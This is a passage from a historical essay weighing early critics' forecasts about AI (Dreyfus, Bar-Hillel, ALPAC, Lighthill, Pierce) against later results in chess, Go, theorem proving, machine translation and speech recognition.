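IBM hired Deep Thought's designers and built Deep Blue, which had hundreds of chips designed for chess and could examine up to about 200 million positions a second. It lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue could only play chess, so Hofstadter's speculation failed along with Levy's. Hofstadter had already begun to change his mind during the first match. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought, but now saw that a machine could play without it, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

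### The brute-force defence

Dreyfus's defenders can reply that Deep Blue did not play chess as people do. A person considers fewer than a hundred positions when choosing a move, and Deep Blue examined more than that in a millionth of a second. It won entirely by what Dreyfus called counting out. It had nothing like the way a player "zeroes in" on an undefended rook, and nobody learned from it how Kasparov thinks.

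All this is true and supports Dreyfus against Simon, who had claimed that chess programs were good models of human thought, but it does not make Dreyfus's forecast correct. In 1965 Dreyfus asked whether fast, accurate machines could "bludgeon through" where people use more elegant techniques, and said that only experiment could tell. Thirty-two years later, Deep Blue showed that they could in chess. Dreyfus had used his loop argument to claim that a program without human tolerance of ambiguity would play crudely or not at all, but Deep Blue played well without it.

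Lighthill's version of the complaint, that the intelligence was human and the machine contributed speed, is harder to dismiss. He made it in 1973, and one could still make it about Deep Blue in 1997, because its programmers had chosen and tuned the thousands of features in its scoring formula with the help of grandmasters.

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in 2017. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess but no example games, openings or scoring formula. It combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search mostly examines the moves with high probability. The network's weights start out random, so the first moves are too. The program then plays itself millions of times, and training adjusts the weights so that the network gives higher probabilities to the moves the search chose and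 its estimates get closer to the actual results. After a few hours of training on several thousand specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs.

*A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (Silver et al., 2018) reports a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Chess programmers had complained that an earlier match put Stockfish at a disadvantage, and this one used more normal conditions. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero made up for the difference by choosing better which positions to examine.

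This is something like zeroing in. The network produces its probabilities from the whole board at once, without a hand-written list of features, and the search then counts out the promising moves. Papert had compared the two stages with parts of a chess program in 1968, when the first stage was a set of hand-written rules. But AlphaZero still searches 60,000 positions a second, far more than a person can, so a defender could say that it only needed a rough sense of where to look.

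In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues built a chess program that doesn't look ahead. They had Stockfish score the legal moves in each position from ten million games, then trained a network to predict those scores. The program uses the network to score each legal move once and plays the highest-scoring one. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there.

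There are two objections to treating this as evidence of intuition in a machine. First, the scores came from Stockfish, which searches, so the calculation was still done, but during training. (Human masters also acquire their judgement through years of working out variations, so this may be less of a difference than it sounds.) Second, at least some of what looks like a single glance seems to include a little calculation. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined a different chess network and found that, in positions with one clear best line, its internal numbers often revealed the move it would play two turns later.

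Simon had said much the same of the human player. Dreyfus had asked why such a search would stop halfway, and the networks suggest a possible answer: a quick look-ahead can be good enough to find the right area but too shallow to settle what to do there. The networks don't show whether people work this way. For machines, Dreyfus's choice between global awareness and counting out was too simple, because a network can learn a mixture of both.

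### Go

Go supported Dreyfus's case better than chess did. A position offers about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly 4 billion lines. Positions are also hard to score. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning, but in Go the stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on its relation to others across the board. McCarthy wrote in his reply to Lighthill that a successful Go program would "certainly" need to break a position into subproblems and combine the results.

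Shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the *New York Times* ran an article on Go as the next test. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played the game, told the paper that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, perhaps longer. He described the programs of 1997 well when he added that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat all of them in a few months.

Go fell less than nineteen years after chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four to one in March 2016. DeepMind had trained one network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the next move, improved it through self-play, and trained a second network to estimate the winner from a given position. AlphaGo used both networks to guide its search for a move. In the second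 game against Lee, it played a move that, by its own network's estimate, a human player had about a one in ten thousand chance of choosing. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake and later admired it. AlphaGo Zero, a version trained without any human games, then beat the program that had played Lee by a hundred games to none.

Hut was right that Go would resist brute force. Faster computers running Deep Blue's method would not have been enough. But his forecast of a hundred years assumed that nobody would find another method, which is the usual weakness in such forecasts. Dreyfus was also partly right. He thought that Go required "global intuition" as well as counting out, which describes AlphaGo reasonably well, but he also thought that no digital computer could have that intuition.

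Even programs that play better than any person can have blind spots, as the old programs did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available Go program stronger than any person. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it easily. It won by exploiting KataGo's tendency to misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring, treating them as safe until it is too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 games out of 15, without a computer's help during play.

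Dreyfus's remark that there will always be games people can win has held up better in Go than one would have expected after 2016. He had in mind moves that the program never examines, whereas KataGo's weakness was in its learned judgement. The barrier still fell, since nobody had said that a machine must have no weaknesses, and the best human players have them too. But a person who can count would see within a few moves that the ring was in trouble. A program can beat every professional in ordinary play without the understanding we would assume in a person who did the same.

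### Theorems

Dreyfus had in mind the undecidable parts of mathematics. Even there, a program can list all possible proofs in order of length and stop when it reaches one that proves the statement. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, as the number of move sequences does in chess. People have no known way to decide every case either.

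Early forecasts for theorem proving were as bad as those for chess. Herbert Gelernter, whose geometry program had proved some school theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus called this the first prediction with a deadline short enough to have already failed. In 1973 Lighthill listed theorem proving as a disappointment, but he allowed that computers were useful for checking cases once a mathematician had reduced a theorem to a long list of them. Three years later Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer this way to prove that four colours are enough for any map.

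Simon had also predicted that a computer would find the proof of an important new theorem by itself. The first good candidate came in 1996. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three particular equations were enough to define a Boolean algebra, the system that underlies ordinary logic. Good mathematicians had failed to settle the question, but William McCune's program EQP found a proof after about eight days of searching. Because Simon specified an "important" theorem, whether this one counts is a matter of taste. If it does, his prediction came true twenty-nine years late, nearly the same delay as for chess.

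EQP worked by search, but most of mathematics has far too many possibilities to search. As in Go, progress came when researchers trained networks to suggest the next step. Mathematics also has a substitute for a game's final score, because a proof written in a language such as Lean is exact enough for a simple program to check every step. A network can then try millions of proofs and learn from the ones that pass, without a person checking them.

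DeepMind's AlphaProof was trained in this way. At the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school students, AlphaProof and a companion geometry program solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours total. Dreyfus had said that a machine could work out the details once a person had structured the problem, and that was still partly true in 2024.

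In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had scored 35 points, enough for gold, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contest's time limits. The contest's own graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists, so Google's result was better verified. Both models failed the sixth problem, which a handful of students solved. Both companies used versions of general-purpose models. Hofstadter's guess that a champion program would also be able to discuss poetry was wrong about chess programs, but it fits these models quite well.

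Olympiad organizers choose problems with known solutions that a talented teenager can find in an hour or two. It is harder to tell whether a machine has proved something new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. The model had found published papers that he had missed. This was useful work, but the solutions were already known, as was the isosceles triangle proof that Pappus had found first.

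A stronger case followed in January 2026, when Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, reported that AI tools had solved another problem on the list more or less by themselves, with a proof written in Lean, and that nobody had found an earlier solution. But the problem's original wording was unclear, so people first had to work out what Erdős probably meant. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement it is given, but mathematicians still have to decide whether that statement captures the intended problem, search the literature for an earlier proof, and judge whether the result matters.

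## What did Bar-Hillel and the ALPAC report rule out in machine translation, and what can machines translate now?

Translations are harder to check than chess games, which have a winner, or proofs in Lean, which a simple program can verify. Two good translators will render the same page differently, and only someone who knows both languages can tell whether either has made a mistake. Dreyfus put translation in his "totally intractable" group without looking at it in much detail. Bar-Hillel and ALPAC had studied it far more closely. Bar-Hillel argued that machines lacked everyday knowledge that good translation needs, while ALPAC tested what machines were producing in the early 1960s and found it hard to read and rarely worth the money.

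### The box in the pen

In *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1959) told the US Office of Naval Research that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable aim. His 1960 appendix made the argument famous.

In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called John finds his toy box, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." French has different words for a playpen and a writing pen, so a translator has to choose. Dictionaries list both meanings, and the grammar allows either. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. But the passage doesn't give the sizes of these objects, and no dictionary or program of the time contained them. A programmer could add a rule that "pen" means a playpen whenever "box" is nearby, but Bar-Hillel thought any such rule would fail on the next example.

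He gave one himself. Suppose a program has a thesaurus that links pens with ink, so that it picks the French word *plume*, a writing pen, whenever an inkstand is nearby. It will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrongly. The two sentences contain exactly the same words. (Winograd schemas, a later test of commonsense reasoning, work in a similar way.)

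Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver suggested that a machine could always determine a word's meaning if it examined enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel agreed that this much context was enough for intelligent readers, because they bring knowledge that the text leaves out. A machine without that knowledge could store the whole book and still lack a fact it needed, such as the size of a playpen.

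Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone should give the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, which he called "utterly chimerical". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. If we know that a room contains exactly eight chairs, we also know that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. We work these facts out when we need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way for a machine to do the same.

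The chairs are a weak example, because any computer can calculate that eight is less than ten without a list of all the numbers above eight. The difficulty is working out that size matters in the sentence about the pen, while the colour of the box and the date don't.

Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But as long as they occurred sometimes, he thought, anyone who promised translations as good as a qualified human's would need a human post-editor to correct the machine's output. He also thought that researchers underestimated the remaining work. The best methods of the day still left at least five or six words in an average Russian scientific sentence with several possible English renderings. He expected the last 20 per cent of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80, with a few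 per cent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

Bar-Hillel still supported using machines in translation. One section heading in his 1960 survey describes commercial, partly mechanised, high-quality translation as attainable in the near future. He wanted researchers to stop waiting for full automation and work out how best to divide the job between machine and editor. Oettinger (1963), who soon afterwards served on ALPAC, broadly agreed with his critique.

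### What ALPAC measured

The agencies that had asked for ALPAC's advice mainly wanted to read Soviet science. ALPAC found that they were not short of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government bureau that paid specialists to translate at home, had about 4,000 people under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government was spending roughly $13 million a year on translation of all kinds. Over ten years it had spent about $20 million on research into machine translation and related subjects.

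John B. Carroll, a member of the committee, tested the quality of translations. He took six English translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines, and shuffled their sentences together. His raters were 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 English speakers who could read scientific Russian. Each rated 144 sentences for clarity on a nine-point scale, without knowing which translation any sentence came from. They then read the original, or a careful translation of it, and rated how much it added to what they had understood. A high rating meant that the translation being tested had lost some of the meaning.

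The undergraduates gave the human translations average clarity scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, but on average readers took twice as long to read the machine translations. In a separate study of reading comprehension, readers of unedited machine output in physics were 21 per cent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. When a post-editor had corrected the output, comprehension was still 13 per cent lower.

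Many of the errors were of the kind Bar-Hillel had described. In an article on space biology, the Air Force's system translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words can mean either. A version of a Georgetown University program translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". IBM researchers counted post-editors' corrections to four machine-translated articles. Words with several meanings were the most common problem in three of the articles, where they affected 8 to 11 per cent of all words.

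The committee then estimated what an agency would pay to translate 11 million Russian words a year:

| Method | Quality, in ALPAC's judgement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the agency's staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine output with post-editing | Fair | $400,000 |
| Commercial contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Translators with machine-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
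| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Unedited machine output | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |

Post-editing cost so much because it saved so little work. In the committee's own trial it took as long as translating from scratch. Unedited output was cheap, but its readers paid for it with their time, and the committee worked out when this cancelled the saving. The saving per 1,000 words is

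S = H − M − W × N × (t − u)

where H and M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and t and u are the hours that each reader needs for the machine's version and the human one. ALPAC's figures were H = $21.60, M = $7.63, W = $10, t = 0.16 and u = 0.08, so S = 13.97 − 0.80N. With one reader, the machine saves $13.17. With 18 readers it loses money, and one agency printed 175 copies of about nine in ten of its translations.

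The formula is biased toward machines because it ignores what readers misunderstand, and against them because it assumes that everyone who receives a copy reads it through. By this formula, raw machine output was already the cheapest choice in 1966 for one person who wanted the gist of one document, a result the committee passed over quickly. Reading for gist later became one of the main uses of machine translation, when millions of people began to paste foreign web pages into free online services.

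ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, and said experts should judge the research on its scientific worth, not its contribution to practical translation. Pierce, the chairman, suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on this across four or five centres. The committee also wanted practical work on measuring translation quality, speeding up human translators and avoiding translations that nobody read.

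The ALPAC report was most enthusiastic about machines that helped translators. At a German armed forces agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a list of the technical terms in each text with their German equivalents. Translators without the list took 66 per cent longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors. In Luxembourg, the European Coal and Steel Community used a computer to search its files for the sentences most like the one a translator was working on. Translators still use software that works this way.

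### What followed from the report

Hutchins, who traced the long collapse in American funding to the report, criticised the committee for considering only what the US government needed, which was mostly English translations of Russian science. It ignored the needs of business, other languages, and countries that had to publish official documents in more than one language. Hutchins also thought it was wrong to count post-editing against machines, since publishers routinely revise human translations too.

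Research continued where the needs were different. Canada had to issue its weather forecasts in English and French, and from 1977 a program called Météo translated them. Its output needed little correction because forecasts use few words in a few fixed patterns. The US Air Force adopted another translation program, Systran, in 1970, four years after ALPAC had questioned why it was paying for machine translation. The European Commission bought Systran in 1976.

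ALPAC's verdict held up as a claim about timing. Ten years later, no program could translate general scientific text well enough to replace a human translator, and Lighthill had endorsed the committee's conclusion in the meantime. Its judgement that machine translation was not useful was less secure. In 1973 Bozena Henisz-Dostert published a survey of scientists who had used Georgetown's unedited machine translations at two nuclear research centres. Most of them called the translations good or acceptable, presumably because they knew the subject well enough to understand the text despite the mistranslations.

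### How machines got past the pen

Systran and similar programs used rules to look up each word, work out the grammar and rearrange the result. To choose between a word's meanings, they relied on glossaries for each field and hand-written rules about nearby words. Bar-Hillel had already pointed out the danger of the glossaries. If a Russian word has the same English rendering in almost every chemistry paper, a chemistry glossary will give that rendering even in the rare paper where the word means something else. Because the mistranslated sentence still makes sense, the editor has no reason to suspect it.

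In the late 1980s Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM replaced the rules with counting. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. For an English sentence *e*, a program of this kind looks for the French sentence *f* that makes

P(*f*) × P(*e* | *f*)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability that someone would write *f* at all, which the program estimates from how often short runs of words occur in French text. The second is the probability of *e* as a translation of *f*. To estimate it, the program needs to know which words correspond, and nobody tells it. It begins by treating every word in a sentence as equally likely to match every word in the sentence's translation. Pairs that keep turning up together then gain probability with each pass through the data.

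These programs handled meaning better when a few neighbouring words were enough to settle it. They would usually translate "pen" correctly when it was next to "ink". For "in the pen", the candidates include *dans le stylo*, which uses the ordinary word for a writing pen, and *dans le parc*, which can mean "in the playpen" but usually means "in the park". *Parc* is a rare translation of "pen", but *dans le parc* is a very common phrase, so the program might choose it correctly without using any information about size.

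Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey criticized "the overestimation of statistics". Brown and colleagues thought researchers had abandoned Weaver's statistical ideas too early, and that the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text.

Machine translation shifted to neural networks from about 2016, when Google began to move its translation service to them. A network represents each word as a list of numbers. In the transformer, the design that most systems have used since 2017, each layer adjusts the numbers for each word according to the other words in the text, giving some of them much more weight than others. By the last layer, the numbers for "pen" depend on "box", "in" and all the other words in the input, however far away they are. But most of these systems translated one sentence at a time, so the earlier sentences about John looking for his toys could not affect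 the translation of "pen". The systems were also trained mainly on existing human translations, in which "pen" rarely means a playpen.

Language models removed much of both limits. They can take in a whole document at once, and their developers train them on far more text in each language than anyone has translated. Even specialised translation systems are now often built from a language model. *Google Translate's Research Submission to WMT2025* (2025) describes further training Google's general-purpose model Gemma 3 on translated sentences, then rewarding it for translations that scored highly on automatic measures of quality. By changing the mix of measures, the researchers could make the output more literal or more creative.

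Bar-Hillel's own sentence is now a poor test of these systems because it appears in textbooks, lectures and papers, nearly always with the answer, and is almost certainly in a language model's training data. New sentences of the same type are a better test. In 2022 Niccolò Campolungo and colleagues published *DiBiMT*, a collection of sentences with ambiguous English words, many used in their less common meanings. The leading commercial and research systems often chose the more frequent meaning even when the sentence ruled it out. A year later Vivek Iyer, Pinzhen Chen and Alexandra Birch found that language models could match or beat specialised systems on this test in four of the five languages they tried. The problem Bar-Hillel identified was still measurable more than sixty years later, but it shrank as machines learned from more text.

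### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They meant that bilingual raters gave its sentences scores that did not differ significantly from those of professional translations. The raters judged each sentence separately.

Two re-evaluations soon showed that the test had hidden the difference. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the system's output with human translations. When judging accuracy, the translators had no significant preference between single sentences, but they preferred the human version of whole articles. In one machine-translated article, for example, the name of a phone app appeared in several forms. Each form was tolerable alone, but together they looked like the names of different apps.

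Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English, which was a problem because translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On sentences originally written in Chinese, human translators were clearly better. Despite both results, the system had come close enough to human translators that the design of the test could decide which was rated higher.

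### Machines against human translators today

The best evidence since then comes from WMT, a yearly conference at which researchers test translation systems on new texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report the 2025 round, which deliberately used harder texts, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For news, social media and speech, they kept the documents that a model, given only the original text, predicted machines would translate worst. All the texts were originally in the source language, which avoided Toral's problem. Professional annotators marked the errors and saw each passage in the context of its document.

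The organisers clustered systems that the scores could not reliably separate. The human translation reached the top cluster in six of 15 language pairs, and in the other nine at least one machine did better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine in 14 pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), a set of slides by one of the organisers, reports that dedicated neural engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below the big language models on every task.

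This continued a trend. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed the earlier WMT rounds in which experts had marked every error. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The exception in the earlier years was Chinese to English, the pair in the Microsoft claim. In 2023, the human translation for that pair came twelfth out of 16, and annotators had marked errors in 87 per cent of its passages.

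A critic could object, based on that figure, that WMT sometimes hires poor translators. It probably does, and a first-rate translator with plenty of time would do better. But Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, and a professional doing a routine commercial job is closer to that standard than a first-rate translator is.

Another objection is that the judges may be biased towards machine translations. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirmed earlier findings that crowd workers mark down human translations that stray from a reference version, and favour literal machine ones. WMT's professional annotators should be less prone to this, but a method that counts errors will still favour cautious translations.

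Automatic scoring is less reliable than either kind of judge. The system that led the 2025 automatic rankings in all but one language pair did considerably worse with human annotators. Developers increasingly train their systems to score well on these measures, which may explain some of the gap. Kim and colleagues also took human translations of the kind scoring programs use as a standard and replaced the names with wrong ones. Even the two best programs then gave the machine's output a higher score about a quarter of the time.

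*North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, says the top systems have mostly "solved" a popular test set based on WMT's 2024 texts, and calls WMT's 2026 set significantly more difficult. WMT (2026) also changed its reference translations. Where it provides any, they are machine output that people have post-edited or that a program has selected and reviewed. For some languages, other translations are therefore now measured against text produced by Bar-Hillel's partnership of machine and editor.

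### Small languages, literature and costly mistakes

The world has about 7,000 languages, and Google Translate covered fewer than 250 of them after a large expansion in 2024. Language models learn from text, and most languages have little of it. WMT's 2025 round included translation from English to Bhojpuri and Maasai, but a good average over 15 language pairs doesn't show how well machines translate the thousands of languages that nobody tests.

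Researchers can sometimes make up for the missing text. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes a system for eleven Indian languages that required no extra training. For each new sentence, it finds existing translations of similar sentences and gives them to Gemini 2.5 Flash as examples, much as the computer in Luxembourg gave them to human translators. The system had the best score on one common measure in nine of 19 tasks. But that measure counts overlap with a reference translation, so a system can score higher than its rivals without translating well.

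Bar-Hillel sounded most certain about literature. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he wrote that the translator of a novel must know the author's background and the social setting, and must have imagination and some original creative ability. Time reported in *Translation Trouble* that he had given up all hope of acceptable machine translation of real literature.

At WMT in 2025, literary texts were the easiest category and transcribed speech the hardest. But the English literary text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction website, and the organisers had too little literary material to select the most difficult passages. The speech texts contained errors from automatic transcription. The result is therefore evidence that machines can translate simple narrative prose, but much weaker evidence about how well they would translate a demanding novel. Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen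 Eger compared published literary translations with the output of language models available in 2024, and found the human versions better and the machine versions more literal and less varied. Those models are now old. Whether newer ones could satisfy a demanding reader of literature is still an open question, which counting errors cannot answer.

In medicine and law, a single mistake can matter more than average accuracy. Elaine Khoong and colleagues (2019) put emergency-department discharge instructions through Google Translate. They judged 92 per cent of the sentences accurate in Spanish and 81 per cent in Chinese, but 2 per cent of the Spanish sentences and 8 per cent of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. Today's systems are much better, yet Kocmi and colleagues still report trouble with specialised terms, unusual input and grammatical gender. In a contract, translating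 one defined term in two ways can make it look like two separate terms. The same kind of inconsistency distinguished the Microsoft system's translations from human ones in 2018.

Modern errors can also be harder to notice. "Cages of different fabrics" is obviously wrong in a biology text, but a language model that mistranslates a word usually produces a fluent sentence around it, so a reader who doesn't know the original language has no warning. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule that requires health-care providers to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical text.

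### How Bar-Hillel's argument fared

Bar-Hillel was right that translation can require knowledge the text does not contain. The sizes of boxes and pens, for example, cannot be worked out from John's story alone. Programs that relied on dictionaries, grammar and a few neighbouring words kept making the errors he predicted, and progress came from methods that drew on more and more outside text.

Bar-Hillel wrongly assumed that somebody would first have to solve the problem of the infinite encyclopedia and write the knowledge down for the machine. People who know how big a playpen is write about babies, toys and blankets in playpens, and about ink in writing pens. Training on enough of these sentences gives a network weights that favour the right reading, even though nobody has entered the measurements.

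Bar-Hillel (1959) listed "machines that will learn to translate" among the basic problems that deserved study, just before he introduced his sentence about the pen. He objected to people who told others to wait for such machines, and his objection was sound advice for the 1960s. But listing them as worth studying is hard to reconcile with his claim a year later that no "imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen".

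Machines can now translate general texts fully automatically, at the level Bar-Hillel specified, in a number of widely used languages, but not in most of the world's languages. Whether they can do the same for demanding literature is unresolved. Bar-Hillel called such translation unattainable "altogether", and its success in some languages refutes that claim. His more cautious claim, that it was unattainable in "the foreseeable future", held for several decades.

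Hospitals and courts still need people to check machine translations, as Bar-Hillel said they would. He argued that a post-editor was necessary because machines would sometimes fail, but average human translators sometimes fail too. Annotators found errors in 19 to 87 per cent of the human passages that Kim and colleagues reviewed, depending on the language pair. If occasional mistakes rule out high quality, then most professionals don't reach it either, and holding machines to that standard is the "superhuman human" fallacy that Papert found in Dreyfus. A hospital has good reason to have a second person check a translated prescription, whether a human or a machine translated it.

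## What did the Lighthill report rule out, and what became of speech, handwriting and conversation?

Bar-Hillel and ALPAC looked closely at one task, but Lighthill judged the whole field in a few pages, with verdicts on reading, listening, conversation, general problem solving, chess and translation. The Science Research Council published his survey with comments from four scientists, not all of them hostile. Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, reviewed the report claim by claim and found that it had damaged British AI through the 1970s, mostly through its reputation among people who had never read it.

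### The categories and the explosion

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading handwriting or translating. Category C used computers to model the central nervous system, and scientists could check those models against experiments. He thought both had real achievements, though fewer than their researchers had hoped.

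Category B, which Lighthill called "Building Robots", was supposed to be the bridge between A and C. He used "robot" to mean any program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, so chess and conversation programs counted, as did machines with cameras and arms. Lighthill thought AI was a single subject only if category B held it together, and that B had achieved the least of the three. He expected the field to split within twenty-five years, with A joining engineering and C joining psychology and neurobiology.

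Lighthill's main argument against general-purpose programs was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program can draw a conclusion from any three of the facts it stores. With 100 facts, there are 161,700 groups of three to try. With a million facts, there are about 167 quadrillion, and every conclusion adds another fact.

Lighthill accepted that some programs had avoided the explosion. His favourite was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of a chemical from measurements of its fragments. But its programmers had studied such measurements closely and built what they learned into the program. He concluded that programs worked only when people supplied a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject, and that a general program would run into the explosion.

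His specific claims varied a good deal in how far they reached:

| Task | Lighthill's verdict | Limit he set |
|---|---|---|
| Reading print | Good progress, after surprising difficulty | None needed |
| Reading handwriting | "Appears completely out of reach" | No date |
| Recognising ordinary speech | Large spending "wholly wasted" | Money already spent |
| Learning words from more and more speakers | Feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits | No date |
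| Teaching by conversation | Not the right decade to begin | The 1970s |
| Conversing about a much wider world than toy blocks | "Opposed violently" by the explosion | The methods then in use |
| General learning systems with a large store of knowledge | "Unrealistic to expect" | The twentieth century |

Lighthill also wrote that speculation beyond the end of the twentieth century was too uncertain to be worth mentioning, so it is reasonable to read his undated verdicts as forecasts to about 2000. Quoting them as claims about what machines could ever do is unfair.

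### The replies

Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, objected to Lighthill's categories. He wrote that his laboratory's robots were equipment for testing theories, much as wind tunnels are for engineers. Aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft design with the study of birds, and Michie wanted an equivalent theory of intelligence, though he admitted that it was still primitive. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not asked their opinion, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's.

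McCarthy likewise found no place in Lighthill's scheme for what he considered AI's main work, the study of problem solving in people, animals and machines. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and usually reduced it with heuristics. Lighthill used his own definition of heuristics, which led him to treat their use as an admission of defeat.

McCarthy conceded, however, that AI had been "only moderately successful" so far. He wrote that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. He also acknowledged that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed.

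Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, gave the best answer on the combinatorial explosion. He wrote that nobody could yet know how far heuristics would let programs cope with very large stores of knowledge, so Lighthill's pessimism was "almost an act of faith". But he also admitted that there was no solution in sight for making a program create its own heuristics. That admission looks more important now, because speech, handwriting and conversation all became much easier for machines when programs could learn what to look for.

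### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, was even harder on speech recognition. In a 1969 letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he accused the field of living on glamour and deceit, and compared most of its researchers to "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers".

Pierce also argued that people do not hear every sound or even every word distinctly, but know roughly what a conversation is about and guess the rest. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises one of Pierce's examples, in which native English speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine to type whatever anyone said was "simply impossible" unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's.

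Furui writes that the letter halted speech recognition research at Bell Laboratories for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT revived it. The argument did not justify stopping, because nobody knew how much English a program could transcribe from sound and grammar alone. A program that takes spoken commands can also do some of the guessing Pierce described, because only a few commands make sense at any moment.

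Other laboratories carried on. In 1976, three years after Lighthill's report, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy program understood about 95 per cent of the sentences that several speakers read to it. The sentences had to fit a fixed grammar, so this was not ordinary speech, but Harpy's vocabulary of 1,011 words was far larger than ten digits.

### How machines learned to listen

In the 1970s James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM began to treat speech recognition as a problem in probability. For a recorded sound *A*, such a program looks for the sequence of words *W* that makes

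P(*W*) × P(*A* | *W*)

as large as possible. IBM's translation researchers later borrowed this formula from their colleagues in speech. Here the program estimates the second factor from recordings with transcripts. It estimates the first from large amounts of text, which is a crude version of Pierce's guessing.

Despite the explosion, a program can do this if P(*W*) takes account only of pairs of neighbouring words. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^30 possible sentences of ten words, and a million million different sequences can have "block" as their fifth word. But whatever comes next depends only on "block", so the program can keep the best of these sequences and discard the rest. At each step it compares 1,000 possible previous words for each of 1,000 possible next words, which is a million comparisons, or about ten million for the whole sentence. Real programs do this with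 short slices of sound, since the word boundaries aren't known in advance.

Andrew Viterbi had published this method in 1967, five years before Lighthill wrote his report. Like alpha-beta pruning in chess, it discards only possibilities that cannot affect the answer. This saves computation only if we assume that each word depends on just the few words before it. Words also depend on much earlier ones, but the assumption was close enough to the truth to be useful.

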